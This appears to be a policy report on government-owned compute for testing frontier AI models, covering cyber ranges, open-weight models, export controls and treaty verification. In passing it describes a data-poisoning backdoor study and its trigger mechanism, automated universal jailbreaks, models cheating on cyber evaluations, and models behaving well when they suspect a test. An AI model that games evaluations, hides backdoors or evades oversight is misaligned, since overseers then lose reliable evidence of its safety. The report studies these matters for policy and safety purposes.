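As a compromise, UK AISI no longer gives its cyber tests open internet access by default, and it is building network controls that allow only some connections, along with live monitoring that can block actions. The network controls could let an agent download a tool but not post on a public website. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

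The replays suggest that testers can learn much of what the July incident revealed without a connection. An attack in a simulation is a real warning, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take it seriously even if the model says it suspects a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence. A sealed site is therefore more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe.

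Researchers who train a misaligned model on purpose have more reason to keep the model itself inside a sealed site. Geodesic could publish its models, including the one trained on stories of bad AI, because they are too weak to do much damage. Such a model near the frontier would be far more dangerous. A cloud company might refuse to host it, and the researchers would need a machine they could keep off every outside network for as long as the model existed.

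## What would it be worth if the main danger is misuse?

If the main danger is people who use AI to attack computer networks or build weapons, a few hundred government-controlled GPUs would be most useful for tests that involve state secrets and for experiments that alter open-weight models. Most other misuse tests take little compute, and evaluators can run them on a company's servers. Those tests lack realistic exercises hard enough for the newest models.

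### Secrets and safeguards

To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a tester needs questions and a way to mark the answers. For nuclear weapons both can be classified, so the DOE laboratories are a natural place for that work. The questions can be as sensitive as the answers. A list of the points where amateurs usually fail when making a nerve agent would be useful to an amateur even without the solutions. If the test ran on a company's servers, they might store that list, and few of the company's staff would have clearance to see it. The tester therefore has to bring the model to a machine approved for secret data.

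Intelligence agencies have a similar advantage in cyber testing. An agency that knows of an unpublished software flaw can give a model the program and ask it to look for weaknesses. If the model finds the flaw, it can't have memorised it from its training data, as it might have with a published one. Running the same test on a company's server would risk revealing the flaw. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government networks, has taken a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme.

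The advantage varies by subject. Nuclear weapons design is largely secret, but a good deal of dangerous biology is in published papers, and most criminal hackers use well-known methods.

Testers also want models without safeguards, the refusals and filters that developers add to block dangerous requests. Testing a model this way shows what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights, rather than what an ordinary user could get. Some people will defeat the safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for writing "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, and it worked against the best-defended systems. But a developer can turn off the safeguards for testers on the developer's own servers, so this need alone doesn't justify buying GPUs.

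### CAISI's agreements with the companies

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The agreements also cover tests after release and joint research, and they build on earlier partnerships that CAISI renegotiated to fit the AI Action Plan. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

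CAISI convenes a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), through which experts from other agencies can take part in the tests. This gives CAISI access to weapons and intelligence specialists it could hardly afford to hire. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the news article *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI will test the models in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. It is not public how many of the 40 evaluations involved classified material.

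It is also not public whose compute the tests run on. For unclassified tests, the simplest arrangement would be for CAISI to use the developer's servers. Classified tests need an approved site, but the government doesn't have to own it, because Amazon and Microsoft both run cloud data centres approved for secret work. Microsoft could then host tests of its own models. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a NIST notice asking which companies could host and run open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations, which is one sign that CAISI may lack enough hardware of its own. Such a notice is a market survey and doesn't commit the government to buy anything.

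Some misuse tests depend more on people than on computing power. An "uplift" study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, so most of the cost is recruiting and supervising participants. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

### AISI's cyber ranges

The most detailed public results on misuse come from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines, and its designers left a route in. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, according to Constantin, and the UK's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), checked the design.

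| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

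The figures for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt on Zero Energy, but an unrelated fault ended it early.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper than its predecessor, with a median cost of $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the medians are typical, the 23 completed runs by the two models cost about $6,700 in total.

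Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several limits of the result. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI will run separate tests starting outside and inside the network. Despite these limits, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models can probably do more than this test measured.

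Zero Energy's most important omission may be a security team, because without one it didn't test whether a model could get past human defenders. Irregular, a private security firm, found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with success rates of 52 and 51 percent. Those figures suggest that the ability to get past defenders has improved much less than the others.

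UK AISI meant the cyber range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it, and more GPUs would not have helped. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model succeeded before counting the success. A testing body facing mainly cyber misuse would probably get more from a second team of range builders than from a second cluster.

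### Open-weight models

Testing open-weight models is the clearest case for a government having its own compute. Testers can run these models without going through a developer's server, so nobody can withdraw access halfway through a test. Anyone can already download the weights, so the machine doesn't need SL5 protection against theft. An ordinary public machine such as Isambard-AI would do, unless the testers used secret data or made the model more dangerous.

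The best open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The first part used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

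The gap was wider on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because AISI has few ranges and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so they asked again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the same of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model that helped write attack code without refusing.

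These tests were cheap. If a model of that size could run at 1,000 tokens per second per GPU, the full set of short tasks would take at most about 240 GPU-hours, and ten attempts at The Last Ones at the 100-million-token limit would take about 280. Renting H100s for both would cost $1,000 to $1,600. At developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

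AISI did not run the open models through the developers' services, but it is not stated whether it used its own GPUs or another company's. A government can rent the compute for this kind of test, as CAISI's notice suggests it hoped to do. Owning the compute therefore adds little to a simple comparison of abilities.

Government-controlled compute adds more when testers want to change the model. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not make a special effort to get their best performance, as an attacker with time and a few GPUs could. In October 2026, UK AISI tested a possible safeguard for open-weight protein models, which predict or design biological molecules. The developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The method was effective and selective, but fine-tuning could undo some of its protection, and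 testers have to fine-tune the models themselves to find that out.

Developers can act on a test only before they publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after its launch on 16 July, while its developer, Moonshot AI, was planning to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed well below the newest frontier models. On one test, which used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the leading US models averaged about 76 percent. Had the result been alarming, Moonshot could still have held the weights back. A government cluster could have helped in those eleven days only if Moonshot had supplied the weights early.

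### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before its training is finished. Most training text comes from the public web, where anyone can post. UK AISI's backdoor study, run on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many planted documents an attacker needs.

The simple backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random words. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, varied the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller sizes, and repeated every combination with three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

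A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough for every model size tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of their training text.

If an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, a developer has to remove nearly all of them. Adding more clean text would not dilute the attack, as it would if the attack depended on the poisoned share of the data. An attacker who plants 25,000 documents would still succeed against a filter that catches 99 percent, because 250 would get through.

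Gibberish is easy to measure and does little harm, so the study can't show whether 250 documents would also teach a model to leave security holes in the programs it writes. It also doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for frontier models. By the standard approximation, training the largest model in the study took about 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run.

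On the same approximation, all 72 models would have taken about 200,000 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on the whole of Isambard-AI. Renting that many H100-hours would cost $400,000 to $600,000, which is most or all of an average grant from AISI's fund for outside researchers.

### Would the same machines help defenders?

A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes on its own research platform.

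A testing cluster would have plenty of spare time for such work. If 512 GPUs were busy with tests 30 percent of the time, they would have about 3.1 million GPU-hours a year left over. At 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, that is enough for about 110,000 searches of 100 million tokens each.

But the best models for the job are usually closed, and defenders can already reach them through an API. The government would need its own machine mainly where the code or network is secret, as in a weapons system. It might also want to keep a list of unrepaired flaws in public services off a company's servers. Open-weight models on a government cluster could do that work, though they would miss some flaws that the newest closed models would find.

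Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and a faulty automatic repair could break a hospital's booking system, causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Attackers who fail can easily try again. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Spare GPUs would therefore be a modest side benefit for defence, limited by how fast people can check and install repairs.

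### Don't the companies already run these tests?

Companies do test their models for misuse. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, if the model can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said its own preliminary tests could not rule out that level. AISI's Zero Energy result supported the rating OpenAI later gave both Astra models, so in this case the government's test confirmed what the company already suspected.

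Private testers can also do some of the work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be right, because the targets differed and AISI's had no active defenders. But a minister who had read only Irregular's assessment would have been more reassured than one who had read both.

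Public testing also lets AISI put different companies' models through the same range, as it plans to do with Zero Energy, whereas each company mostly measures its own models in its own way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs based only on trust in institutions. The same should apply to a company's safety claims. A government can provide a useful second opinion on ordinary cyber tests without GPUs of its own, and its results may be the only ones available for tests built on classified knowledge.

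### Who can act on a result?

A finding is worth little if nobody can act on it, and the developer can act most directly. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI already had its own evidence, so AISI's test may not have led to these restrictions.

Governments may be able to delay or restrict a release, but the rules are often unclear. When CAISI announced its agreements, the administration did not disclose what controls, if any, it would impose after a bad result. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports on a private NSA effort to slow AI models, which Axios likens to "a secret regulatory regime". Secret pressure can work faster than legislation, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly or on good evidence.

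Defenders can act without anyone's permission. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations take weeks to install patches, so a warning is most useful well before attacks begin.

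Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Testing what the most capable model can do would have done little to stop these attacks, which succeed because organisations leave known weaknesses unrepaired.

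Tests of frontier models are more useful as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one with Astra's hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027, and nobody could recall it. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps. A network owner who learned of the Zero Energy result in December would have a few months to prepare, but would lose some of that time if the testing body could not publish promptly.

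## What would it be worth in a contest between states, and could it feed the race?

If the main danger is rivalry between states, a few hundred government-controlled GPUs would be most useful for finding out how good a rival's models are. They could also help rivals verify that both sides are keeping an agreement. They would give a smaller country only limited protection against a foreign government that withdraws a model. A cluster of that size is too small to feed a race, but some of the machines governments now plan are large enough.

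### Judging a rival's models

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST has since renamed the center, and its mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also covers the spread of foreign systems and searching them for backdoors.

| Report | Model and developer | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
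| September 2025 | Three models from DeepSeek | The best US model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and cyber tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Level with US models released about 6 months earlier overall, and 4 months earlier in cyber |
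| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Better than GLM-5.2 in cyber, but well below the best US models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The V4 Pro report shows why an independent test is useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched US models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it eight months behind. Developers can choose benchmarks that flatter their models, and published questions can end up in training data. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included two that are not fully public. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent, against 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

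CAISI combined the scores with a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

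The eight-month figure is uncertain. CAISI limited models to a million tokens per task on PortBench and on its hard cyber test, weighting some kinds of token more heavily than others. AISI's research on longer runs suggests that a higher limit could change the gap, especially in cyber tasks.

CAISI needed compute it controlled for this work, but it didn't need to own the chips. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on CAISI's cloud servers, using three types of Nvidia GPU. They avoided Z.ai's service and other companies' copies of the model because these might have behaved differently. Using Z.ai's service would also have shown the test questions to a Chinese company. To make sure they were running the model properly, the testers first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores.

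Testers can do much less without the weights. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before its planned open-weight release, they could run only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Independent testing of Chinese models therefore depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. If the best companies stopped, a government cluster would have none of their new models to run.

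A government cluster could be most useful for finding hidden faults in models. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security. Behaviour can vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

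A backdoor would be harder to find, because it might respond only to a phrase that no tester thinks of typing. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covers the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards, but includes no test for backdoors. Researchers looking for one would have to examine the model's internal calculations and practise on models with planted backdoors, which they could do on a modest cluster.

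CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to a department that promotes American AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick using the first report to declare that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI has published findings that favour its country's rivals. In 2025 it found that a US model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but seven months later it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

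Accurate measurements could calm a race as well as feed it. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which was part of why the United States built more of its own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Americans had been ahead. A government that believed DeepSeek's figures would think China was two months behind, and might cut corners on safety to protect such a small lead. But published gaps can also become a scoreboard, and a report that the gap was closing would strengthen the case for a faster buildout.

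### Working through a conflict

A war or blockade could cut a testing body off from its suppliers. Renting compute would be risky then, even from a friendly cloud company, because the priority agreements proposed in the AI Action Plan would put the Defense Department ahead of CAISI.

If replacement chips stopped arriving, a government-owned cluster would keep running but slowly shrink. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year, a cluster of 512 GPUs would have about 417 left after four years. That is enough for most testing, so a chip shortage would hurt a small cluster far less than a company that has to grow to keep up with competitors.

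In a conflict, testers could check models that the armed forces might want to deploy quickly without proper examination, and any copy of an enemy's model that intelligence officers obtained. But this work depends on the cluster running without outside services, with software and model weights already in place. A cluster that has to contact a company's server to start a job could fail on the first day.

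### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone, days after their release. Public reports trace the order to a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to build cyberattacks.

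On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the order for Mythos 5. By 1 July Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers the order legally novel. The department had previously published advice that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

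Foreign politicians reacted with alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some had already called Washington's ability to cut off American AI a "kill switch". The UK and the EU asked for exemptions. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, the administration reportedly would not restore British access, though EU and American officials discussed a trusted-partner scheme.

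Public compute would have helped only a little, because the order withdrew models and left every chip in Europe running. Britain's Isambard-AI had no copy of Fable 5 to run, but it could have run an open-weight model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. So the strongest substitute that no American official could switch off probably came from China, which raises doubts about backdoors.

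If each official used 500,000 tokens over an eight-hour working day and each GPU processed 1,000 tokens a second, a cluster of 512 GPUs used as such a fallback could serve about 29,000 officials. Isambard-AI could serve about 310,000 of the more than half a million civil servants if every research project on it stopped. Neither could also serve the country's hospitals and companies.

A second supplier was a quicker remedy. Shamir (2026) argues in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the short-term damage was limited because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and remained available. A second American supplier protects against an order aimed at one company, but it would not help if Washington restricted every American developer at once.

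Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, also suggests that Europe could build data centres and rent them to American AI companies, which would then lose money if their government cut Europe off. The companies need the capacity. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus cluster, which belongs to its competitor xAI. A reader commenting below the essay objects that control comes from legal jurisdiction over the company, wherever its servers are, and points out that the June order applied to foreign employees inside American laboratories. The reader seems right that Washington would still hold the power to cut Europe off. Hosting could make it more reluctant to use that power, but this would take far more compute than any testing body needs.

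Smaller states could share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a consortium with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the UK to pool compute. For testing alone, an agreement with Washington might be worth more than a consortium, because AISI depends on American companies for the models it most needs to examine. A standing exemption for allied testing bodies would cost almost nothing.

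The reaction to the order also shows how an argument for independence can become one for racing. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised the British approach for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. A government that wants to replace an American frontier model must train its own and keep training new ones.

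### Checking an agreement between rivals

Rival states might agree to limit how they train AI, or to test models for dangerous abilities before deploying them widely. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but would not want to reveal its own models and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to get such proof. Some use security features inside AI chips, or devices attached to the chips that record network traffic or power use. Others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work.

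Small government clusters would matter most for checking declared training runs. In one approach, the developer records exactly what it did and saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors choose stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a "trusted cluster" that both sides have physically secured. If the results match, the developer probably described the run honestly. Power meters at the developer's data centre help show whether the declared work accounts for all the compute used.

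A rough calculation suggests that a cluster for testing AI would be about the right size to check a developer's reports about a run. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 100,000 equal stretches and gives false reports on 1 percent of them. Inspectors who repeat 300 randomly chosen stretches have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie. The repeats would take 3 × 10²³ operations, or about 19 days on 512 H100s at the speed assumed earlier. If 5 percent of the reports were false, repeating 59 stretches would give the same chance and take about four days.

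That method can't find undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues treat these as a separate problem, for which states would need intelligence work, whistleblowers and other evidence. Repeating a run also gives slightly different results each time unless engineers control the small variations that arise when many chips work together, and a state could hide cheating within those differences.

A cluster that one rival owns wouldn't be neutral, because the other side would suspect hidden equipment that copied its weights. A neutral site would need hardware that both sides had examined and guards that both accepted, perhaps in a third country. Singapore is one candidate, since its AI safety institute has already taken part in Google's double-blind test. But a national testing body could develop the methods on its own machine and then hand them over to the neutral site.

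Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical methods could be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. A government that wants the option of an agreement has to pay for that research before there is an agreement to verify. Verification is therefore one of the better arguments for testing compute if states are competing over AI, although it helps only if rivals eventually want to cooperate.

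### The same machine can train

Every benefit described so far comes from machines that could also train AI. If a rival mistook testing compute for an attempt to win an AI race, the result could be what political scientists call a "security dilemma", in which one state takes a step to protect itself, other states feel threatened and respond, and all of them end up less safe.

The likelihood of that depends mostly on the cluster's size. A cluster of 512 recent GPUs draws about a megawatt and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would draw about 200 megawatts, and satellite images could show the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines, but not what the GPUs were doing. Baker and colleagues count such images only as a supplement to stronger methods. A cautious rival would probably assume that a machine of that size was for training, even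 if its owner had said otherwise.

A rival should also worry about uses other than training. Testers who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and confirm that it can break into a hardened network, have made something an intelligence agency could use. At 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, 512 GPUs could run about 440 attacks a day, each using 100 million tokens. A state could rent GPUs for this anyway, so the cluster adds little to its power. The testers' knowledge and their modified models are more valuable to an attacker than the chips.

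### Proposals for a state AI project

Some proposals call for a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the project top priority for supplies. It did not propose a government testing machine as the means of acquiring AGI.

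Gladstone AI's report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examined what a government-backed effort to build superintelligence would need. Its main concerns were spies, sabotage of data centres, dependence on Chinese parts and the risk of losing control of the AI. These serious obstacles to a state project also apply, on a much smaller scale, to a secure test site that holds companies' model weights.

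A government trying to win an AI race would gain almost nothing by taking over a testing cluster, because competing would cost at least a thousand times as much as the cluster does. The 512-GPU cluster in the earlier worked example would cost about $15 million a year. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for its Colossus contract alone and also rents compute elsewhere, and a government would have to spend at least on that scale.

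A government that wanted a state project would also have faster ways to start one than converting a research machine. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much of the country's compute to a government project that private frontier training became impossible, though lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. A better reason to worry is that public compute could make a state project easier to begin, by providing staff, secure buildings and experience running large models.

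### Three machines compared

The four questions from the first section have different answers for a testing cluster, a national research machine and the machines of DOE's Genesis Mission.

| Question | 512-GPU testing cluster | Isambard-AI | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Evaluations and fine-tuning | Research in many fields, start-ups and AISI's work | Science, energy and national security |
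| How long would 10²⁶ operations take? | About 18 years | About 20 months | About two weeks on the planned Solstice machine |
| Who allocates the time? | The testing body | Mainly UKRI and its parent department, with a track for AISI | DOE, with a share for its company partners |
| How easily could someone repurpose it? | Easily for running or altering models, hardly at all for frontier training | The government could pause projects to free the machine, but thousands of users would notice | Technically easy, though partners and scientists have claims on the hours |

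The testing cluster is too small to help in a race, so a rival has little reason to care what it is for or who runs it. Isambard-AI is harder to judge. It is large enough to train a frontier model slowly, and the government could use its power to pause projects for an urgent national need to make room for a training run as well as an emergency test. The best safeguard is that many people outside government use the machine, so if they all lost access at once, the news would be public within a day.

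DOE has announced no plan to train a model that competes with the companies' best, but a Chinese analyst reading the Genesis Mission's documents could reasonably treat it as part of a race. Solstice would be large enough to train such a model, the order that created the mission compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the mission's slides list a team for "AI self improvement". Calling the machines a safety resource because testers use 1 percent of them would not change the analyst's view, and might make rivals more suspicious of real testing sites.

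### Whose power would it increase?

State compute could also threaten a government's own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a state today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one leader would remove that check. The danger is greater if a few people have sole access to the strongest systems, or if someone has secretly trained widely used systems to be loyal to him or her.

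Sitaraman and Pascal make nearly the opposite argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper from Vanderbilt University. They argue that a few private companies already control the most important AI systems, and that a government that depends on those companies has trouble regulating them or acting without their consent. They want the government to build its own AI capacity, including models, as a check on private power, and to regulate the companies more like public utilities.

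Each paper is persuasive about a different kind of government compute. A testing body that can inspect companies' models makes a coup harder because it can look for secret loyalties, which the companies themselves may have put there. Davidson and colleagues want governments to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, but they advise against a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The state models that Sitaraman and Pascal favour would carry a greater risk of a coup than a testing body would, depending on how many people could use and inspect them.

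The number of GPUs is a poor guide to this risk. A secure site with 512 GPUs couldn't train a large model, but it could hold the newest models from every American company, with their safeguards off, under the control of one agency. That would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Requiring testers to delete the weights after each test would reduce the risk, but it would leave no old versions for comparison.

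All the American bodies involved, including CAISI, DOE and the NSA, belong to the executive branch, and the June order showed how quickly that branch can act on a model without asking anyone else. Congress has no comparable technical body, but it could give its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, a few percent of the time on one cluster and the staff to use it. Congress could then check the executive's claims about a model without relying on the agency or the company.

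### Safeguards against misuse of the machine

The simplest safeguard is to publish who gets computing time. DOE's INCITE programme does this for open science, listing each project and its hours. The UK publishes the terms of its calls and some of the awards to start-ups, but not the size of AISI's share. For classified machines, a government might at most reveal the proportion of hours that went to each broad purpose.

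Supercomputers also record the user, number of GPUs and running time of every job. Their managers usually limit a job to a day or so. A long training run can get around this limit by saving its progress and restarting, but it would then appear in the records as a long series of large, similar jobs, which an auditor could spot without any new technology.

No country appears to have adopted a size limit for its own AI compute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it set no maximum, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government could cap its own testing cluster by law, or spread the GPUs over several sites with slow links between them. RAND researchers have proposed chips that exchange data quickly only within a fixed group, which would let a tester run a large model but make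 the chips hard to combine into a bigger machine.

For a state project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training a new model or giving a model more freedom to act. The proposal also includes internal auditors, protected channels for staff who object, and rules for an emergency pause. Nobody has tried this on a government AI project. The nearest precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the weapons sites, including the laboratories that now run AI. It can inspect and make recommendations, but the secretary of energy can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would need binding authority from Congress, because a project in a hurry to beat a rival would be the most likely to overrule its advisers.

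Outside inspection has its longest record in fields other than AI. International inspectors have visited civil nuclear sites for decades, and American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under a 1987 treaty. The closest equivalent in AI is Google's double-blind pilot, in which outsiders tested one model on Google's own cloud. Inspectors could become a danger if they stole secrets or gained the power to shut machines down, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

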